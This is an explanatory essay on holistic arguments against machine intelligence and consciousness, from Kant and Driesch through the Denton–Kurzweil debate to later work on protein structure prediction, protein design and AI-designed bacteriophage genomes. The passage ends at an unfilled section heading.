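# Can machines replicate living wholes? Holistic arguments against machine intelligence and machine consciousness

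## What does the holistic argument claim?

Defenders of holistic arguments against machine intelligence hold that a living thing is a whole whose parts make and sustain one another, and that minds depend on wholes of this kind. They conclude that machines cannot have minds, because people assemble them from separately made parts. The biologist Michael Denton used one version to argue against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of thinking machines. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen stated another mathematically. A further version concerns only consciousness and is usually called biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a physical phenomenon that depends on properties of living things.

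Holistic arguments rest on a contrast that is older than the computer. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it. A watch also does not grow a replacement for a missing wheel, repair itself, or turn raw material into more watches. A tree does all of this to some degree. It produces other trees of its kind and turns matter from outside into its own substance. Its parts also sustain each other. The tree produces leaves, the leaves sustain the stem, and a tree that repeatedly loses its leaves dies.

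Kant allowed that a watch is a whole of a sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* describes two conditions he set. First, the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition because the watchmaker shaped each wheel for its place. Second, the parts must be causes and effects of one another's form. A watch does not meet this condition because the cause of its wheels is a person outside it. A holist's claim therefore has to be about where a machine's parts come from and what keeps them in existence, since a machine's parts can depend on their relation to the whole.

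Kant drew a weaker conclusion from this than his successors often do. He thought that no human being could understand how even a blade of grass comes about by mechanical causes alone. But he attributed this to the human understanding, which has to work from parts to wholes, and he explicitly declined to conclude that an organism could not be produced mechanically. The comparison with the watch also does not concern thought. Pigliucci and Boudry (2010), in *Why Machine-Information Metaphors are Bad for Science and Science Education*, remark that Darwin flatly contradicted Kant's pessimism by explaining how complex adaptation arises without a designer. Their point is fair but limited, because natural selection explains the history of grasses and leaves open how a single blade develops from a seed.

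### Holism with and without a vital force

Many naturalists in Kant's day assumed that living things were made of a special kind of matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Kant assumed something similar. This is a form of vitalism, the view that life involves something beyond physics and chemistry. The most famous experimental argument for vitalism came a century later from the embryologist Hans Driesch.

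Driesch was trying to confirm a result of Wilhelm Roux's. In 1888 Roux had killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell had grown into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell's fate was already fixed. Megan Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, describes how Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins in 1891, but separated the two cells instead of killing one. He shook two-celled embryos in sea water until he had about fifty separated cells, thirty of which survived the first divisions. He expected half-embryos, but the next morning he found small, complete larvae.

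Driesch came to believe that no machine could do what an embryo does when it is cut in two and each half forms a whole body. He reasoned that if an arrangement of parts laid out a whole body, half of that arrangement would lay out only half a body. He concluded that something other than an arrangement of physical and chemical parts had to be guiding development, and he called it *entelechy*, a word he borrowed from Aristotle. He acknowledged that this was a proof by elimination, which ruled out only the alternatives he could think of.

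Biologists have since found the alternatives he missed. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, repeated the experiment on a Japanese species and filmed it. A halved embryo first spreads into a flat plate of cells, then curls into a cup, then closes into a ball. The cup closes because its cells contract, using the same pair of proteins that contract muscle, and stick to one another at special junctions. When the team blocked one of the contracting proteins with a drug, every treated embryo stopped at the cup stage, while over 90% of untreated ones closed. When they suppressed a junction protein, 8% closed, against 82% of controls. Closing leaves the embryo's front and rear ends almost touching, but a chemical signal that sea-urchin embryos already use to lay out the body returns them to opposite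 poles about six hours later. Some of these tests had two or three repeats, and all were on one species, but the explanation involves only ordinary cell chemistry.

A half-sized larva needs a half-sized gut, but its cells cannot sense the whole animal. *Embryonic scaling* (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026) reviews how embryos keep their proportions. Many body patterns depend on a morphogen, a substance whose concentration falls off across the embryo so that cells take on different fates at different concentrations. If the embryo shrinks and the gradient does not, the boundaries form in the wrong places. Mathematical analysis shows that a closed system of reacting and diffusing chemicals can keep its proportions at a different size only if at least one component varies with the size of the system. In sea urchins, the review identifies two protein-cutting enzymes as such components. But when the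 upper and lower tiers of cells are separated at the eight-cell stage, they do not behave as scaled-down embryos. This is what one would expect if successful scaling depends on the materials each piece inherits.

Driesch was right that what an early cell becomes depends on the whole it belongs to, but wrong that this requires an entelechy. Most holists today accept the observation and reject the entelechy. Their holism is a claim about organisation. They hold that the parts of a living thing depend on the whole, by physical and chemical means, for their form and working, and that nobody can understand or build the whole from parts taken separately. Driesch ruled out machines because he could not conceive of one that could do what the embryo does, and his mistake is a warning against arguing that way.

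### The argument in four steps

In *Organisms*, Nicholson (2013) argues against describing organisms as machines, and defends holism without appealing to vital forces. He sees the basic difference as one of purpose. A machine works towards ends that its maker or user gives it, whereas an organism works to keep itself in existence. Most of his other contrasts follow from this one. A machine's parts exist before the machine does and keep their properties outside it, while an organism's parts take shape as the whole develops, and the whole keeps replacing their material. Bigger wheels would make a watch bigger, but Nicholson cites experiments from the 1940s in which newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, and therefore larger cells, still grew a kidney duct of normal size. One to three large cells took the place of the usual three to five.

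Nicholson also argues that a thermostat stays intact when switched off, while an organism that stops working falls apart. Frozen embryos are a difficult case for this claim because they can resume development after years in storage, but they don't undermine his larger point about maintenance.

To get from organisms to minds takes more. Written out, the argument runs:

1. An organism is a whole whose parts produce and maintain one another.
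2. A machine is not a whole of this kind.
3. Intelligence, or consciousness, depends on being such a whole.
4. So no machine can be intelligent, or conscious.

Someone can reject any of these while accepting the rest.

A tradition running from Descartes to much of molecular biology rejects step 1 and holds that an organism is a very intricate machine. Nicholson concedes that biologists have learned a great deal by treating organs and cells this way. He says this works because a part, considered alone, does resemble a machine, since it relies on something outside itself (the organism) for upkeep. A system is modular if its parts keep their form and function outside the whole, and Nicholson's opponents can take the same success as evidence that organisms are more modular than he allows. Kant noticed that a bud from one tree will grow on another, and even suggested regarding each twig as a separate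 tree living off its neighbour. Mutual dependence comes in degrees, so one can fairly ask how much of it the argument needs.

Whether step 2 is true depends on what "machine" means. If a machine is anything made by design, step 2 can be denied on Nicholson's own terms, because he grants that a living system engineered from scratch would have purposes of its own, provided that it then produced, maintained and repaired itself. If a machine is by definition a thing with independent parts, step 2 holds, but the conclusion applies only to artefacts with independent parts, which include watches and perhaps present computers. William Paley, the theologian who made the watch famous as an argument for God, saw no conflict between design and reproduction. Pigliucci and Boudry recount that in 1802 he imagined a watch that could make other watches, and thought it would only increase our admiration for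 the watchmaker.

The argument depends most on step 3, which has the least support from biology. An oak meets both of Kant's conditions, but few people think oaks are intelligent. On most views, then, being a self-producing whole is not enough for a mind, and the holist has to show that it is still necessary. The main opposing view is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects within a system, not by the system's material. Computational functionalism is the more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind or be conscious. Supporters of either view usually accept substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials, such as neurons or silicon. If they are right, an organism's way of making and repairing itself is one way to keep a mind running, and there may be others.

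Much of the disagreement over step 3 is about the difference between simulating a process and instantiating it. A simulation represents a process, while an instantiation is a real case of it. A computer model of a sea-urchin embryo may predict when the cup will close, but it contains no cells and no actual cup. For some other processes, a simulation is also an instantiation. A program that simulates an adding machine does add. Holists tend to think minds are like the embryo, while functionalists think they are like addition. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, take the holist side for living cognition, which they tie to self-production. They accept that a computer can simulate living things in specific respects, but deny that an algorithm could fully capture how a system produces the conditions of its own existence. They present this as an interpretation,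 and a functionalist can accept it about metabolism without accepting it about thought.

A reader can accept the first three steps for every machine built so far without accepting the fourth. The fourth step says that no machine *can* have a mind, which follows only if step 2 is true of every machine anyone could ever build.

### Three conclusions, at three strengths

Writers on both sides often shift between three versions of step 4. The first is that machines cannot match people's intelligent behaviour, such as proving theorems, running a laboratory or holding a conversation. The second is that machines cannot be conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one, however well it performs. The third is that nobody can copy a particular organism, for example with a brain emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does.

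Replication, intelligence and consciousness can each occur without the others. A machine might outdo people at everything without feeling anything, or be conscious but not very intelligent. Copying a particular person might prove hopeless, because too much depends on the exact state of too many cells, even if building a different kind of intelligence proved easy. Showing that organisms are hard to copy therefore does not yet establish anything about machines that are not copies of anyone.

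A case in Nicholson's paper bears on the first two. In 1950 the cyberneticians Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener maintained that if a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, we must, to be consistent, attribute the same kind of purpose to both. Nicholson answers that very different means can produce the same behaviour. He cites the mechanical duck built by the eighteenth-century engineer Jacques de Vaucanson, which seemed to digest because it swallowed grain and then excreted. An examination after Vaucanson's death showed that someone had loaded the excrement beforehand. The duck is a good reason not to infer an inner process from outward performance. But the same reasoning also weakens the case of a holist who wants to set limits on performance. If different inner workings can produce the same behaviour, then lacking an organism's workings does not by itself stop a machine from behaving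 intelligently. The holist must also show that intelligent behaviour can have only one kind of cause.

The difference matters for the technological singularity, a predicted period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The prediction is about what machines do, so an argument that they cannot be conscious could be sound without refuting it.

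Each conclusion also comes in different strengths. The weakest version is that nobody has done it yet. Nicholson wrote in 2013 that nobody had artificially created an organism. He answered a much-publicised 2010 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute by pointing out that the researchers had put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into an existing cell, which supplied everything else. This version rests on a survey of results, so one new result can overturn it.

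A stronger claim is that digital computers cannot replicate living wholes. Surveys of past failures are weak evidence for this, because we would expect the same failures if the task were merely difficult. The claim needs an argument about computation itself, like the one Rosen tried to give. If such an argument succeeded, it would apply to a program on any computer, however fast, but it would not rule out devices that work without running programs.

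The strongest claim is that only living things can be intelligent or conscious. This rules out every lifeless device, digital or otherwise, and its defenders must say which property of living things makes intelligence or consciousness possible and why nothing else could have that property. Yet even this claim does not exclude an artificial mind. If Nicholson is right that a self-producing system made in a laboratory would count as an organism, an engineer who wanted to make a mind would have to build something alive, and this kind of holism gives no reason why that would be impossible.

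## How did Michael Denton argue against thinking machines, and what did Ray Kurzweil answer?

In 2002 Michael Denton, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, published the essay "Organism and Machine: The Flawed Analogy" in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a collection in which critics responded to Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and Kurzweil answered them. Denton disputed an assumption he found behind the forecasts, that a living thing is a kind of machine. Kurzweil reworked his answer for *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "The Criticism from Holism".

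The collection came from the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, the view that a designing intelligence, rather than unguided evolution, produced some features of living things. Several of the critics were fellows of the Institute, according to the publisher's blurb in the bioethics centre CBHD's *Are We Spiritual Machines?* listing. The editor, Jay Richards, was a senior fellow and programme director there, according to the moderator of ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book. Another contributor, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, was also a senior fellow. Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003) credits him with helping to bring intelligent design to public attention.

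None of this settles whether Denton was right. His premises are about how the parts of organisms depend on one another, and none of them involves a designer. Nicholson made much the same contrast between organisms and machines in a peer-reviewed journal with no link to the Institute. If anything, Denton's essay fits poorly with intelligent design, whose defenders often compare cells to machines to infer an engineer.

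### Denton's argument

Denton began by conceding that Kurzweil is right if organisms are machines, because a brain would then be a machine that thinks, and engineers could expect to build others. He therefore set out to show that organisms are not machines, starting with things that organisms do and machines do not.

He named four such abilities: self-replication, change of form, regeneration and self-assembly. A bacterium copies itself in under an hour, a caterpillar turns into a moth, a newt regrows a lost leg, and a newly made protein folds into its working shape without a mould or a tool. Machines in 2002 did nothing comparable. Denton thought this was because engineers make machines from parts that exist independently, whereas the parts of an organism exist only in the whole.

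Denton's smallest example was the protein, a chain of typically a few hundred amino acids. How one stretch of the chain bends depends on the rest of the chain, so the same short run of amino acids can take different shapes in different proteins. Denton saw this kind of dependence at every scale up to the brain. Ribosomes, for example, make a cell's proteins, and they consist partly of proteins made by other ribosomes. He added that nobody could work out the form of a protein, a ribosome or a cell from even the most exhaustive study of an organism's genes.

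Denton argued that if the parts of a living thing exist only in the whole, an engineer cannot specify them one at a time and then assemble them. The engineer would have to specify the entire thing at once, from the top down, which Denton called a completely novel approach. He thought the gap between the two ways of designing was unbridgeable, and concluded that organisms and machines "belong to different categories of being".

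The essay ends with an argument about minds. Denton calls replication, regeneration and the rest the "lesser" vital characteristics of organisms, and considers conscious self-reflection the most remarkable one. He argues that if engineers cannot give a machine even the lesser characteristics, we have no grounds for expecting them to give it conscious self-reflection.

Denton also overstated his opponents' position when he wrote that almost all professional biologists believe they can fully describe an organism by studying its parts in isolation, like the cogs of a watch. The research on halved sea-urchin embryos, in which biologists trace how cells act on one another, doesn't fit that description. Most biologists reject a vital force but still study interactions.

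### From missing abilities to missing minds

Denton opens by granting that if organisms are machines, Kurzweil is right. This concession can make the rest of his argument look stronger than it is, because it does not follow that Kurzweil is wrong if organisms are not machines. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both do long division, and we can trust the calculator without deciding whether the child is a machine. Even if Denton showed that organisms are not machines, he would still need a separate argument that machines cannot think.

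The closing step is meant to supply that reason, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it generalises from what engineers had not yet done. A record of failure is stronger evidence the longer people have tried and the better their tools. Programmable electronic computers were less than sixty years old in 2002, and Kurzweil pointed out that researchers had only recently become able even to visualise the folded shapes of proteins. He also reported a conversation in which Denton agreed that the problem of protein folding would eventually be solved, perhaps within a decade. If Denton said this, he did not regard protein folding, his own smallest example, as a permanent barrier. (Programs now predict the shapes of most proteins well, and the next section discusses how much this counts against holism.) About ten years later Denton was still making the case for cells, but he and his colleagues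 then held only that a revival of holistic biology could not be easily discounted.

The other weakness doesn't depend on what engineers have achieved. The inference works only if conscious thought needs the lesser abilities, as Denton assumed. Living things give that assumption little support, because the lesser abilities don't rise and fall with intelligence. A newt can regrow a leg and a flatworm can regrow its head, but people can do neither. A mule is sterile, but nobody thinks it therefore perceives less than a horse does. Most of the nerve cells in an adult human brain never divide again.

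A holist can answer that all these animals still maintain themselves. A nerve cell that never divides continually replaces its proteins, and it dies if it stops. Self-maintenance is a better candidate for something that thought requires, and it is closer to what Nicholson regards as basic to organisms. But all the thinkers we know of are animals with common ancestors, so they share many features that may have nothing to do with thinking. Self-maintenance could be essential to thought or only to animals, and to decide which, a holist would have to say what it contributes to thinking.

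Machines built since then offer a test of the assumption, at least as it applies to behaviour. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, a reply to Kurzweil written when the collection was new, Dembski listed things he had not found neural networks and evolved programs able to do. One was to understand language above the level of a three-year-old. Programs built on neural networks now converse at length, translate, and write working software. Their use of language has long surpassed a three-year-old's, even if one denies that they understand it. They do all this without regrowing, reassembling or reproducing any part of themselves, so a great deal of intelligent behaviour does not depend on the lesser vital characteristics, though other things may.

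The result does not cover Denton's last term, *conscious self-reflection*. The phrase combines the ability to reason about one's own reasoning with a conscious experience, and a machine could have the ability without the experience. Denton's conclusion is therefore easier to refute for the ability than for the experience.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil stated his thesis in the title of his first reply, "Applying Organic Design Principles to Machines Is Not an Analogy But a Sound Strategy". He accepted much of Denton's account of organisms and said he shared Denton's wonder at them. But he objected that Denton had made a "leap of faith" from the beauty of biological design to the belief that only biology can use it.

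Denton and Kurzweil disagreed partly over the word "machine". Kurzweil used it for anything that derives from human-directed design, while Denton used it for a thing put together from independent parts. Kurzweil found support on this point in Denton's own writing, which said that success with organic forms would take a new, top-down kind of design. Kurzweil called this sound advice and said that he and others already worked that way.

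Kurzweil next argued that Denton had separated the two categories too sharply, because biological systems are not completely holistic, contemporary machines are not completely modular, and everything lies on a continuum between the two. Organs and brain regions have mechanisms that researchers can identify, and he said in 2005 that researchers had already modelled how several dozen brain regions transform information. This work should have been hopeless if every part of the brain affected every other part in ways that mattered.

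Kurzweil was right that modularity comes in degrees, which counts against the view that a single sharp line separates organisms from artefacts. But his version of the criticism, that in biology "every element affects every other", is cruder than anything Denton needed. A holist can accept that the visual areas of the brain do a recognisable job, which a researcher can model without modelling the liver. A successful model of that job would not refute the holist's point, which is that the visual areas take shape within a developing brain and last only as long as a body supplies them and their own cells keep rebuilding them.

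### Designs that nobody assembles part by part

Kurzweil's most concrete evidence against Denton came from two methods of making things. One is the genetic algorithm, a search procedure modeled on natural selection. Suppose an engineer wants a small wire antenna. She describes each possible antenna by a string of numbers that gives the length of every segment and the angle of every bend. A computer generates many strings at random and simulates how well each antenna would work. It discards the worst, splices together pieces of the better strings, changes a few numbers at random, and repeats this over many generations.

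Working antennas evolved this way can look like bent paper clips. How much each bend helps depends on all the others, so nobody could have perfected them one by one. Kurzweil described the process as "all at once", with many small changes spread over the whole design. He said Denton's description of organic molecules as apparently illogical and lacking obvious modularity matched what he had seen genetic algorithms produce.

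His other example was the neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts a very large number of connections a little at a time, until the network as a whole gives better answers. Usually no single connection holds a readable fact or rule, and the same connection contributes to many different answers. The network is an artefact, but no one designed its parts separately and fitted them together.

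Together these examples refute the claim that people can only make modular things, which was an important part of Denton's case. Kurzweil claimed more for them. He stressed that such methods use randomness, so each run gives a different result, and that the physicist Stephen Wolfram had shown that simple fixed rules can produce effects nobody can predict. This is a reply to people who say that machines are too predictable to resemble minds, but it has little to do with holism. A thing can be unpredictable, as a roulette wheel is, without its parts making or maintaining one another.

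### What the evolved antenna lacks

"Modular" covers two properties that usually go together in ordinary machines. A part removed from the whole may keep its *function*, as a battery does. It may also keep its *form*, remaining the same object. A segment cut from an evolved antenna loses its function, because it receives nothing useful on its own, but it is still a piece of wire with the same length and bend. A leaf that falls from a tree loses its function and then, as it decays, its form.

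By Kant's test, an evolved antenna is still like a watch, because its parts do not produce one another. A supplier drew the wire and a technician bent it. A trained neural network also fails the test, because its connection strengths are numbers in the memory of a computer that the network did not build and cannot repair. Kurzweil's genetic algorithms make designs, but neither the algorithms nor the designs make or maintain the hardware. Denton's list began with a living thing's ability to make and maintain its own parts, and Kurzweil answered with examples of a different ability.

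Dembski also objected that a person has to write a genetic algorithm's fitness function, the formula that scores candidates. He quoted the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who observed that this formula has to contain both the engineer's conscious goals and her common sense, much of which she could not put into words. If she forgets to specify that an antenna must fit inside its casing, the algorithm may well produce one that doesn't. Dembski concluded that the intelligence comes from the engineer and that the algorithm only searches.

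He was partly right. Fitness functions are hard to write well, and people choose the purpose an evolved antenna serves. But a formula that scores reception does not contain the crooked shape that turns out to receive best. The search finds a shape that the engineer did not know beforehand and may be unable to explain even after seeing it. Artificial evolution also does not always need an explicit score. Thomas Ray, a biologist and fellow contributor to the 2002 collection, had become known for populations of self-copying computer programs that competed for memory and processing time, in which the programs that left more copies became more common. Accordingly, Ray's complaint in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* was different from Denton's. He objected to Kurzweil's plan to make intelligent machines by copying human brains into computers.

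Even Ray's programs ran on computers that people had built, so a holist can still claim that no artefact of this kind produces itself. Kurzweil never showed that machines have the properties that set organisms apart, but he needed to only if thought depends on those properties.

### Are the patterns enough?

Kurzweil did not expect the missing properties to matter. He accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack, usually called emergent properties, and noted that Denton himself described organic forms as emergent. He thought these properties come from patterns, meaning how things are arranged and interact, and that patterns are not confined to living matter. Elsewhere in the same chapter he put it more strongly: "The patterns are more important than the materials that embody them." In the 2002 online discussion, he told a participant that nothing inherent in biological systems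 "cannot be emulated with nonbiological systems".

This is substrate independence in different words, and Kurzweil had to show that thinking is like addition, which a program can actually perform, rather than like the growth of an embryo, which it can only simulate. He had reasonable evidence for skills such as recognising a face, since programs were already doing that, but he only asserted the claim for mental life in general, as Denton had asserted the opposite.

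Dembski raised a different objection to the same point. Kurzweil had written that we directly experience the patterns that underlie things, and Dembski asked who "we" are. If a person is also a pattern, then patterns are interpreting other patterns, and he thought the first-person point of view disappears. He compared the brain to a book, which informs only when somebody reads it. The reader in this comparison is a mind distinct from the brain, and Dembski said openly that this "I" is the extra-material ingredient that materialists leave out. This dualism does not help a holist who believes that a living body does its own thinking. It also raises the question of what enables the reader to understand.

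Evidence that machines can be non-modular is a good reply to Denton, but it doesn't answer Dembski's objection. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that Dembski and Denton share a limited view of machines as things that people can only build in modules. Dembski had already denied this. He wrote that he was quite aware that complex systems have properties nobody can reduce to modules, and he gave Denton's account of proteins as an example. But he doubted that any such property amounts to a mind.

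Kurzweil also argued that engineers can skip most of the biology. He wrote that recreating what the brain does does not require folding proteins, and he pointed to implants that already worked inside people's brains. In the 2002 discussion he mentioned devices for deafness and Parkinson's disease, and said that no clear line separates these first replacements from an entirely artificial brain. The implants are good evidence against an extreme holism on which a foreign part could never do a job in a living whole, but weaker evidence that someone could build the whole out of such parts. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses, and the living brain around it has to learn what the pulses mean. The patient's tissue heals around the device and maintains itself, while a surgeon has to replace the device if it breaks.

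The same difficulty affects Kurzweil's figures for the genome. Denton had said that genes alone do not determine organic form. Kurzweil agreed that we also need the design of the ribosome and other molecules that make DNA work, but he thought that adding them would not greatly increase the amount of design information. In 2002 he estimated that the human genome contains about 6 billion bits and compresses to about 24 million bytes, of which roughly half concern the brain. On his account, this information sets up a partly random initial wiring, which learning then refines. He considered a program of 12 million bytes unremarkable, so he concluded that the design of a brain should be within reach.

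Kurzweil was right that the list of ingredients would not get much longer, because the genome already contains the genes for the ribosome's own proteins. But the length of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how hard they are to carry out, just as a short recipe still requires a kitchen and a cook. The genome works only inside a cell that already has membranes, working ribosomes and, in an egg, materials laid down in particular places. Twelve million bytes are enough to build a brain starting from a living human egg, but we can't infer from Kurzweil's figure how much information an engineer would need to start from silicon, or to reproduce the brain's abilities without growing an embryo.

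### Where Kurzweil stopped

Kurzweil's reply was about matching human thought, and he treated consciousness as a separate question. He predicted that machines would eventually behave with all the emotional subtlety of people, and that most people would then accept them as conscious. In both the online discussion and the 2005 book, he called the prediction of acceptance political and psychological. He did not claim to have proved that such machines would have experiences, since he thought no objective observation could settle the matter. Kurzweil was sensible to limit his claim in this way, but it meant that he did not answer the part of Denton's conclusion that concerned experience, for which Denton had not given an adequate argument.

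A participant in the online discussion, who gave his name as Chris, tried to supply an argument. He said that a machine's components occupy separate places and are causally independent of each other at any one moment, whereas consciousness is unified, and he asked how anyone could get that unity from an assemblage of parts. Kurzweil replied that a machine sufficiently like a biological human would share whatever unity a human has. He could have added that nerve cells also occupy separate places and that signals take time to pass between them, so if separation in space ruled out a unified consciousness, it would rule it out for brains too. Chris suggested that our unity comes from the universe as a whole, but machines are also part of the universe, so this gives no reason why they should lack it.

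### Schulman on breathing

Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, granted Kurzweil for the sake of argument that a machine could replicate every phenomenon of human life. But Schulman worried that the people who proposed to do this would not recognise what they had to replicate, because their method is to take a human activity apart and keep the pieces they can use.

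His example was Kurzweil's proposal to replace the heart and lungs with more reliable devices. Kurzweil wrote that once machines supply the body with oxygen, nobody will need to breathe, and people who enjoy breathing can have the sensation virtually. Kurzweil divides breathing into a function, supplying oxygen, and a pleasant sensation, so that an engineer can improve each separately.

Schulman replied that the division leaves out most of what breathing is. Breathing is closely linked to the nervous system's control of the rest of the body, and slow breathing can relieve stress. It is also unusual in that we do it both deliberately and in our sleep. Drawing on an essay by Alan Rubenstein, Schulman described breathing as something the whole organism does towards the world because it feels a need. On this view, the relief of a swimmer who comes up gasping from the bottom of a river is what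 staying alive feels like, rather than a pleasure that happens to accompany the intake of oxygen, so a virtual breath that sustains nobody cannot be the same experience, however accurate the sensation.

One reader asked whether this made him a vitalist. It doesn't, because his argument doesn't require a vital force. A more searching reply was that experience resides in the brain, so a sufficiently good virtual reality would be indistinguishable from the real thing. If the simulation included the air hunger and the belief that one's life was at stake, it is hard to see what difference the swimmer could notice. Schulman could still correctly say that she was not keeping herself alive, whether or not that changed how she felt. Another reader agreed that the joy of breathing would be lost but thought this acceptable, given how many infants die for lack of oxygen.

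Engineers could in principle deal with Schulman's point about physiology by finding out what else breathing does and reproducing that as well. His point about need is harder to deal with, since the proposal was precisely to get rid of the need. What an activity is can depend on what it is for, which Kurzweil's account of patterns leaves out, and a designer who separates the two may preserve both pieces and lose the activity. But this is an objection to a particular plan for improving human beings, and it does not imply that a machine that never breathed would be unable to think or feel. Schulman's account also gives no reason why a machine with needs of its own, one that had to take in something from its surroundings to go on existing, could not have its own equivalent of coming up for air.

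## How much of a living thing has been predicted, built or simulated from its parts?

Denton's 2002 essay contains several claims that later work could test. He wrote that nobody could infer a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and that nobody had designed a new working protein even 100 amino acids long. He thought a new virus was even further off. He also wrote that nobody had even conceived of a machine that could copy itself.

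A single success is enough to refute any one of these claims, but it may not refute holism. Whether it does depends on how researchers achieved it, and in particular on what they took ready-made from living things.

### Proteins

Biochemists had known since the 1960s that the amino acid sequence of many proteins determines their shape. Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme called ribonuclease with chemicals, and when he removed the chemicals, the chain refolded into its working form in a test tube, with no cell present. But in 2002 nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence, because a chain has far too many possible arrangements to check one by one.

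The standard test of protein shape prediction is CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give entrants only the sequences. At the fourteenth contest, in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score reflects how many amino acids the program places close to their measured positions, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 roughly equivalent to a laboratory measurement. Denton's claim is now false for most proteins that have a single stable shape.

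AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the whole chain rather than from separate pieces. It looks up related proteins in many other species and finds positions that tend to change together. If a change at position 20 usually comes with a change at position 85, the two probably touch in the folded protein. The program then estimates how every amino acid lies in relation to every other, and revises all these estimates together several times. Denton was right that each stretch depends on the whole chain, but wrong to think that this made the shape impossible to predict.

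A holist can correctly object that AlphaFold 2 learned from what evolution had already produced, so DeepMind did not derive protein shapes from physics alone. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 measured shapes, most of them natural proteins, and it relies on finding related sequences among the many variants that species have evolved. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it predicts the finished shape without modelling how the chain folds. But the objection does little to defend Denton's claim, which was about whether anyone could infer the shape at all, however they learned to do it.

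Designing a protein that never evolved is a better test of how much people understand. The designer starts with a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. In 2003, a year after Denton's essay, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. They sketched the fold and built a rough backbone for it from short fragments of known proteins. A program then chose amino acids to suit the backbone, adjusted the backbone to suit the amino acids, and repeated both steps many times. The real protein's backbone matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms, which is less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

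Top7 failed Denton's test because it had 93 amino acids, slightly too few, and did nothing except hold its shape. Baker's group passed the test in 2023 with LuxSit, a designed enzyme of 117 amino acids that produces light. By 2025 designers had made enzymes that carry out reactions in several steps, and proteins that protected mice from lethal snake toxins. In the same year BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that stick to a chosen target, was reported to produce working designs 10% to 100% of the time, depending on the target.

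Designed enzymes are still usually slower than natural ones, and the programs that design them were trained on natural proteins. Even so, both of Denton's claims about proteins have failed. This does not refute his claims about larger wholes, because an isolated protein can fold in a test tube but cannot make another protein.

### Viruses

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes the first complete phage genomes designed by AI models. The team started from ΦX174, a natural phage that infects *E. coli*. In Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, Brian Hie, who led the work, explained that biologists know ΦX174 so well that the team could tell how new any change to it was.

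ΦX174 is small but hard to redesign. It has 11 genes in about 5,400 letters of DNA, and some overlap, so one letter can belong to two genes. A designer who changes a letter to improve one gene may spoil another, and a single wrong letter can be fatal. When the team ran six widely used gene-finding programs on ΦX174, none found all 11.

The team used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn to predict DNA letters much as chatbots learn to predict words. The training data included more than two million phage genomes, and the team trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes from ΦX174's family. The team then gave the models the first few letters of ΦX174's genome and had them write the rest. One or two letters were too few to produce anything like ΦX174, while nine or more could make the models simply repeat it. The team discarded any genome that failed certain checks,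 such as when the protein that attaches to the host differed too much from ΦX174's.

They picked 302 designs and managed to build 285. Sixteen of these, or about 6%, produced phages that stopped the target strain of *E. coli* from growing. Nine of the sixteen had exactly the sequence the models had generated. The other seven had picked up small changes, some of which the phages needed to work. A mixture of the new phages soon overcame two strains of *E. coli* that resist ΦX174, which a mixture of ΦX174's natural relatives could not do.

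The 6% success rate is far higher than random changes would have achieved. In ΦX174, about one in five changes that alter a protein is lethal. If such changes acted independently, a genome with 30 of them would survive about once in 800 tries (0.8 multiplied by itself 30 times). Among the designs with 25 to 50 such changes, 11 of 42 worked. Some of the difference must arise because the models tended to make changes that natural phages already tolerate, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models had learned how the parts of a genome fit together.

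One of the phages is better evidence of that. It carries a shortened gene from a distant relative, the phage G4. The gene codes for a protein that helps pack DNA into the virus's shell. Earlier experimenters had put G4's version of the gene into ordinary ΦX174 and found that the virus no longer worked. The gene does work in the new phage, and electron microscope images indicate that the protein sits differently in the shell. This example supports the holist's view, because the same part fails in one whole and works in another. But it also means that people can design a new whole despite such dependence, if their method takes the rest of the genome into account.

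The new phages are genetically close to natural ones. Their genomes are between 93.2% and 98.8% identical to those of their nearest natural relatives, although King and colleagues note that some definitions would count anything below 95% as a new species. The designs most similar to a natural genome had the highest success rate, with 46.2% of those at least 98% identical working. Most of the designs that failed had well over a hundred changes to their proteins.

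The designed genomes also needed a living host. The team put each one into *E. coli* cells, which used their own ribosomes, enzymes and raw materials to make phages from it. Natural phages depend on their hosts in the same way, so this isn't a defect in the design, but it limits what the result shows about organisms. A virus doesn't meet Kant's conditions, because its parts don't maintain one another and a cell produces them all. Denton was right that a new virus would take longer than a new protein, but it took only a little over twenty years, and nobody had to work out how to build a self-producing whole.

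### Machines that copy themselves

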